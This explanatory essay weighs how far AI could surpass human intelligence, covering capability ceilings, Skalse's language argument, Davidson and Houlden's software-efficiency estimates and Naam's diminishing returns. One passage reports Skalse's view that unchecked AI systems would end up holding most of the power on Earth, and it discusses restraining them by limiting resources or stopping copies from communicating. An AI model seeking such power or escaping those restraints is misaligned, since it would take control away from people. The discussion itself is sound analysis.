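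The central difficulty is that history happens only once, but the Forecasting Research Institute has a way round it. The Institute is having AI forecast what happens in games of *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload the same saved game as often as they like and count how many times each outcome occurs. The Institute wants to use this to study conditional forecasts, but the counts also give a good estimate of p, the probability of each outcome, which researchers don't have for real events. With p, they could work out how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable, at least in a world much simpler than ours.

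## What this implies for how capable AI can become

Repeated games of *Freeciv* could show how close forecasters come to the limit in that game, but not how capable AI can become in general. Anyone who concludes that AI can go far beyond people because human thinking is suboptimal has to assume that the possible improvements are large and extend to most of what people use intelligence for. Those who think human thinking is already near the best possible expect AI to surpass people only slightly, if at all.

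### Three kinds of ceiling

A task ceiling is the best possible performance at one task. In the Monty Hall game, for example, no mind can win more than two times in three on average. A learning ceiling is the greatest skill a learner could get from a given amount of experience and computation. Chollet's bound on intelligence is an example. An effect ceiling is the most that thinking could achieve in the world, where results also depend on materials, measurements, money and time.

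A system can be at one of these ceilings and far below another. A pocket calculator is at the task ceiling for multiplication but cannot learn. A perfect learner would still have to wait five years for the results of a five-year drug trial.

Even close to the best possible performance on a task, small improvements can matter a lot. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a similar example. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes rises towards infinity, so the same progress can look like a plateau in accuracy and an explosion in time between mistakes.

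### Skalse's argument

In *How Smart Are Humans?*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse questions a common argument for expecting AI to go far beyond people. The argument is that people build computers and spacecraft and no other species comes close, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if we were at the top of it. Like Cannell, Skalse thinks the gap between people and other animals may come mostly from language, which would give people a very large advantage even if they were no better than other primates at solving problems. Skalse suggests that, apart from language, people might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and thinks this roughly fits what we observe.

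A species that already has language can't gain the same advantage from it again. If this is right, AI might still become much more intelligent than people, but Skalse would expect "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

One commenter replied that people can learn physics with the right training, but no amount of training can teach it to an animal. Skalse answered that nobody knows what animals could learn if they had language, and would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. Children who grew up without language can't settle the question, because the few known cases also involved severe neglect or abuse.

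In the same discussion, Skalse argued that an AI that rewrites its own software, but gets no extra computers, memory or data, can improve only until its methods are Pareto-optimal. This means that no other method would do better at one task without doing worse at another or using more resources. For strong, sustained self-improvement, Skalse argued, both the first human-level AI and the human brain must be very far from that point. The comparison with animals seemed to show that better methods can get vastly better results from similar resources, but language makes that comparison less reliable.

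On some tasks, making software much more efficient improves its performance only slightly. Skalse's example is a program that checks whether any combination of yes-or-no settings satisfies a list of conditions. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, the hardest cases take exponentially more work as the list grows. If each extra setting doubles the work, a program 1,000 times as efficient can handle only about ten more settings in the same time. Ramez Naam used the same branch of theory in an older essay to argue against runaway AI progress, though Gwern disputes his argument. But we may not be able to infer much about ordinary cases from the hardest ones. Perfect chess play also gets exponentially harder as the board gets larger, yet programs play far better than people on the normal board.

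Skalse's condition about the brain is also stricter than necessary. Even if the brain were optimal, the first human-level AI could improve a great deal if it started out learning much less efficiently than a person.

### What copying adds

The main reply to Skalse was that AI would have the advantages of language in a much stronger form. A great scientist can spend years training a student and pass on only part of what they know, but a company can copy a whole AI system. The copies can also run faster than a brain. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of human thinking would take about 53 minutes.

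Skalse agreed, and thought unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth in any plausible scenario. But Skalse thought the source of their advantage would still matter, because people could restrain systems that depended on large amounts of memory, data and computing power by limiting those resources, or by stopping copies of the AI from communicating. The commenter thought a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of people would be about as hard to control as one very intelligent AI.

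Another commenter argued that human researchers are nowhere near the best possible, and gave an example from AI. A paper published in 2000 described the benefits of ReLU, a simple rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input. Other researchers ignored it for about a decade, and ReLU became the standard choice only around 2015. Skalse replied that people do far worse than the available information allows, but not necessarily far worse than any feasible computation could do. Nobody can examine every old paper in depth, so even an excellent system would miss things that look obvious afterwards. The example therefore shows that researchers fall short of an ideal observer. A system that could read more papers would probably have found this one sooner, even if it read them no more cleverly than people do.

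### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far the brain is from the best possible learner. They measured training efficiency, which is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of ability, rather than sample efficiency, which is how little experience it needs. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so making software ten times as efficient raises it as much as using ten times as many chips.

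Their estimate starts with the distance from AI to people. They put the computation in a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ operations. Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that would be 10¹⁵ operations per second. A research note from March 2025, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), projected that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations, by assuming that it would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. The gap is

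10²⁹ / 10²⁴ = 10⁵

or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but the figure is a projection, not a measurement of that model. Davidson and Houlden's own paper, from August 2025, instead assumed 10²⁸ operations for the first AI able to do all AI research. That makes the gap four orders of magnitude, and they gave it a range of two to six. Both versions assume that an operation in an AI is as useful as one in a brain. The number for the brain is also uncertain. Cannell's estimate of 10¹⁴ signals per second would make the gap one order of magnitude wider.

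Davidson and Houlden then listed ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person:

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More experience for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | A rule for training language models, applied to the brain |
| More relevant experience | 3 to 10 times | Experts spend at most eight hours a day on focused learning in their field |
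| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | People learn faster from excellent explanations |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Brain signals are slow, and each synapse can adjust only to what happens nearby |
| The best human variations combined | 3 to 10 times | People differ widely in ability |
| A better learning method | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly and has to fit its design into a small genome |
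| Better communication | 3 to 10 times | Language is slow and imprecise |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude, and the high figures to 9 × 10¹³, or nearly 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10, which lowered the high estimate by a factor of 10,000.

Only the first row of the table comes from a formula. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a language model, a model makes the best use of computation when it learns from about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. If each counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data to meet the rule, but a person who takes in one piece per second gets only 10⁹ in 30 years. By this rule, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives. According to a calculation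 for the paper, a smaller network with more data could match the brain using about 30,000 times less computation.

The calculation assumes one piece of data per second, but the eyes alone send the brain far more than that. Taken literally, it also implies that about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations could produce a mind with an adult's abilities, which is around a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Davidson and Houlden don't claim this. They mean their figures to show how much more ability a fixed amount of computation could produce, not how much less computation the same ability could require. They also accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

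The other rows are supported by reasons, but their sizes are judgements. Six of the seven low figures are exactly 3, which looks like a round number chosen to mean "at least something". Those six supply almost three of the four orders of magnitude at the low end, so if they were all worth nothing, the low end would fall to about one order of magnitude. None of the rows uses the experiments on perception or probability problems. The total would also require much larger gains than anyone has observed. The best historical example that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

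### If nothing can learn better than a brain

Suppose the part of the estimate beyond the brain is zero, as it would be if human learning were already the best possible. AI could still improve until its software matched the brain, and developers could also build better chips and more of them. Forethought's March note estimates that better chips could add about six orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit, and that making more of them could add about five, using only solar energy collected on Earth. The totals, in orders of magnitude, are:

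| What improves | With gains beyond the brain | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Software, March note | 9 to 15 | 5 |
| Software, August paper | 6 to 16 | 2 to 6 |
| Software and chip design, March note | about 18 | about 11 |
| Software, chip design and number of chips, March note | about 23 | about 16 |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold per year. The August paper's figures leave room for 6 to 16 years' worth of software progress at that rate after AI can do all AI research, or 2 to 6 years' worth if nothing can learn more efficiently than a brain. Even that limit on learning efficiency would not keep AI at the human level, because a system that learned as efficiently as a person could still use 100,000 times as much computation.

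A nearer limit would, however, make it harder for progress to speed up. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r is the number of times software doubles in effectiveness each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Their median guess is that r starts at 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it then falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would keep speeding up until software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. If it is four orders away, progress would stop speeding up when software is about five times as efficient.

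Two Forethought papers from 2026 change how much we can rely on the old estimate of the distance, though they don't give a new one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI better than people at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Progress could also stop at the limit of neural networks, which may be far below what another kind of system could do with the same computation.

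Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) warns that earlier forecasts, including its author's own, may have been too aggressive. Much of the apparent gain in software efficiency may have come from better training data, often written or selected by human experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better material than they can supply, which is harder. AI may also struggle at first with techniques it invents, because there will be no textbooks or years of online discussion to learn them from. The author expects these problems to slow progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

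### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is much more sceptical. In a March 2026 talk, *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, Naam argued that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal step needs several times as much computation as the one before. Naam said this holds for initial training, later training by trial and error, and longer reasoning. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* finds the same pattern in a model's scores on competition mathematics. The scores form a straight line only because each mark on the chart's horizontal axis stands for a multiple of the computation at the previous one.

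Limits on money and data make the problem worse. Naam put spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion per year and thought one more doubling might be the most companies could afford. If each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last, doubling the budget buys only three-tenths of a step. Models also need exponentially more data for steady gains, and developers have nearly used up the human text on the internet.

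Davidson and Houlden's estimate is compatible with logarithmic returns, because they also count in factors of ten. They disagree with Naam about where further factors of ten could come from. Naam's limits apply to buying chips and collecting data, whereas better software would raise effective compute without more chips or data. If software has little room left to improve, Naam's limits will matter much sooner, so the dispute depends largely on the guesses in the table of improvements.

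Whether the returns look small also depends on the scale used to measure them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess ratings as an example. Gains of 200 points per step look steady, but each step roughly triples the odds of beating a given opponent. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each would also be ahead of the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert is ahead of a typical one, which would put them closer to Skalse's geniuses than to gods.

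Naam also said that runaway self-improvement requires each round to produce more intelligence than it uses, and saw no evidence of this. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, describes how a feedback loop could work without running away. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, going from level 10 to level 10 million would make it improve only seven times as fast, and its progress over time would be close to a straight line. CITP considers this relationship plausible for AI design, but doesn't claim to know whether it holds.

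Teamwork may cause losses too. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, adding more agents to a problem brings more friction and repetition. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their model, where doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 23% faster in the median case. They give a 40% chance that progress won't accelerate after the initial boost from automation, so Naam could be right about runaway growth without contradicting their model. Even without runaway growth, if AI made research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

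The economist Noah Smith reports in the newsletter Noahpinion that, since Naam's talk, an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. This weakens Naam's further claim that AI fails on problems unlike its training data. Naam's doubts are harder to dismiss for problems where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Limits outside the mind

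Smith takes seriously Chollet's idea that human thinking is already near a limit, and quotes Clifford Sosin's argument that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts".

Chaotic systems are a further problem because tiny errors grow until they ruin a prediction. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement would add only another 6.6. A better mind might design better instruments, but it would still need them to predict further ahead.

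*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself inside a data centre. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. An isolated AI that trained to score well on tests might get better mainly at tests, so Reed expects progress in other fields to depend on using AI in those fields and collecting data from them.

Forethought's September paper answers that a trained network may transfer badly to new work, but a good way of learning usually transfers well. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, used one learning method to master both chess and Go, and the human brain evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. An AI that learned as efficiently as people would also need much less data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience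 to learn from. On this argument, AI still needs contact with the real world, as Reed says, but the delay could be short for jobs that many people do. The argument is less convincing for experiments that take years, such as those that track tumour growth, because recording more people doesn't speed them up.

Smith also thinks AI could have enormous effects without being much more intelligent than people. Companies can run more AI workers by building more data centres, whereas the number of human workers depends on the birth rate. Much industrial skill is also spread among employees who can't fully explain it. Smith says nobody at the German firm Zeiss knows the whole method for making its mirrors, which are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. AI could watch every step of such a process and suggest many small improvements. It might also learn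 patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, as language models have done with language. AI's effect ceiling could therefore be far above what people achieve now, even if its learning ceiling were close to ours.

### How much one weak skill should count

The experiments on stated probabilities bear mainly on a task ceiling, which anyone with a pocket calculator can reach once they recognise the problem.

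Experiments in which people learn from cases are more informative about the learning ceiling, but their results differ. People combine sight and touch almost perfectly, while the volunteers in the flight-booking task achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over guessing. In both, the researchers had already defined the possibilities. Scientists and managers often have to think of the possibilities themselves, and no one can calculate how well an ideal observer would do at that. The experiments are least informative about the effect ceiling, because even someone who updates perfectly on the result of a drug trial has to wait for the trial to finish.

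A forecaster can use Bayes's theorem to decide how much the failures should count. Suppose the hypothesis is that human thinking is far below the feasible best at most intellectual work, and the evidence is that people are bad at stated probability problems. If the hypothesis is true, such a weakness is very likely, say 95%. But a mind close to the best at most things could easily have it too, because percentages are so recent, so the chance might be 80% if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is

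0.95 / 0.80 = about 1.2

which raises a probability of 50% to only 54%. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio can't be large unless a generally excellent mind would be unlikely to have this one weakness. Psychologists also made these problems famous because people fail them, just as ARC Prize selected puzzles that people can solve.

A representative sample of tasks would be much more informative. Suppose researchers would find a lot of headroom in 60% of tasks if the hypothesis were true and in 20% if it were false. Each task with a lot of headroom would triple the odds, and each task without it would halve them. If six tasks out of ten had it, the odds would rise by a factor of

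3⁶ × 0.5⁴ = about 46

Real tasks draw on overlapping abilities, so ten of them would provide less evidence than this. But a forecaster could learn more from even a rough survey than from another demonstration that people neglect base rates.

The forecaster must also estimate how much the weak skill limits everything else. If scientists spend 5% of their time weighing up evidence, a machine that did this instantly would make them only about 5% faster. Making those judgements more accurate could help much more. A drug company that overestimates an early result may spend years testing a treatment that was never likely to work, and a more accurate estimate at the start could save those years.
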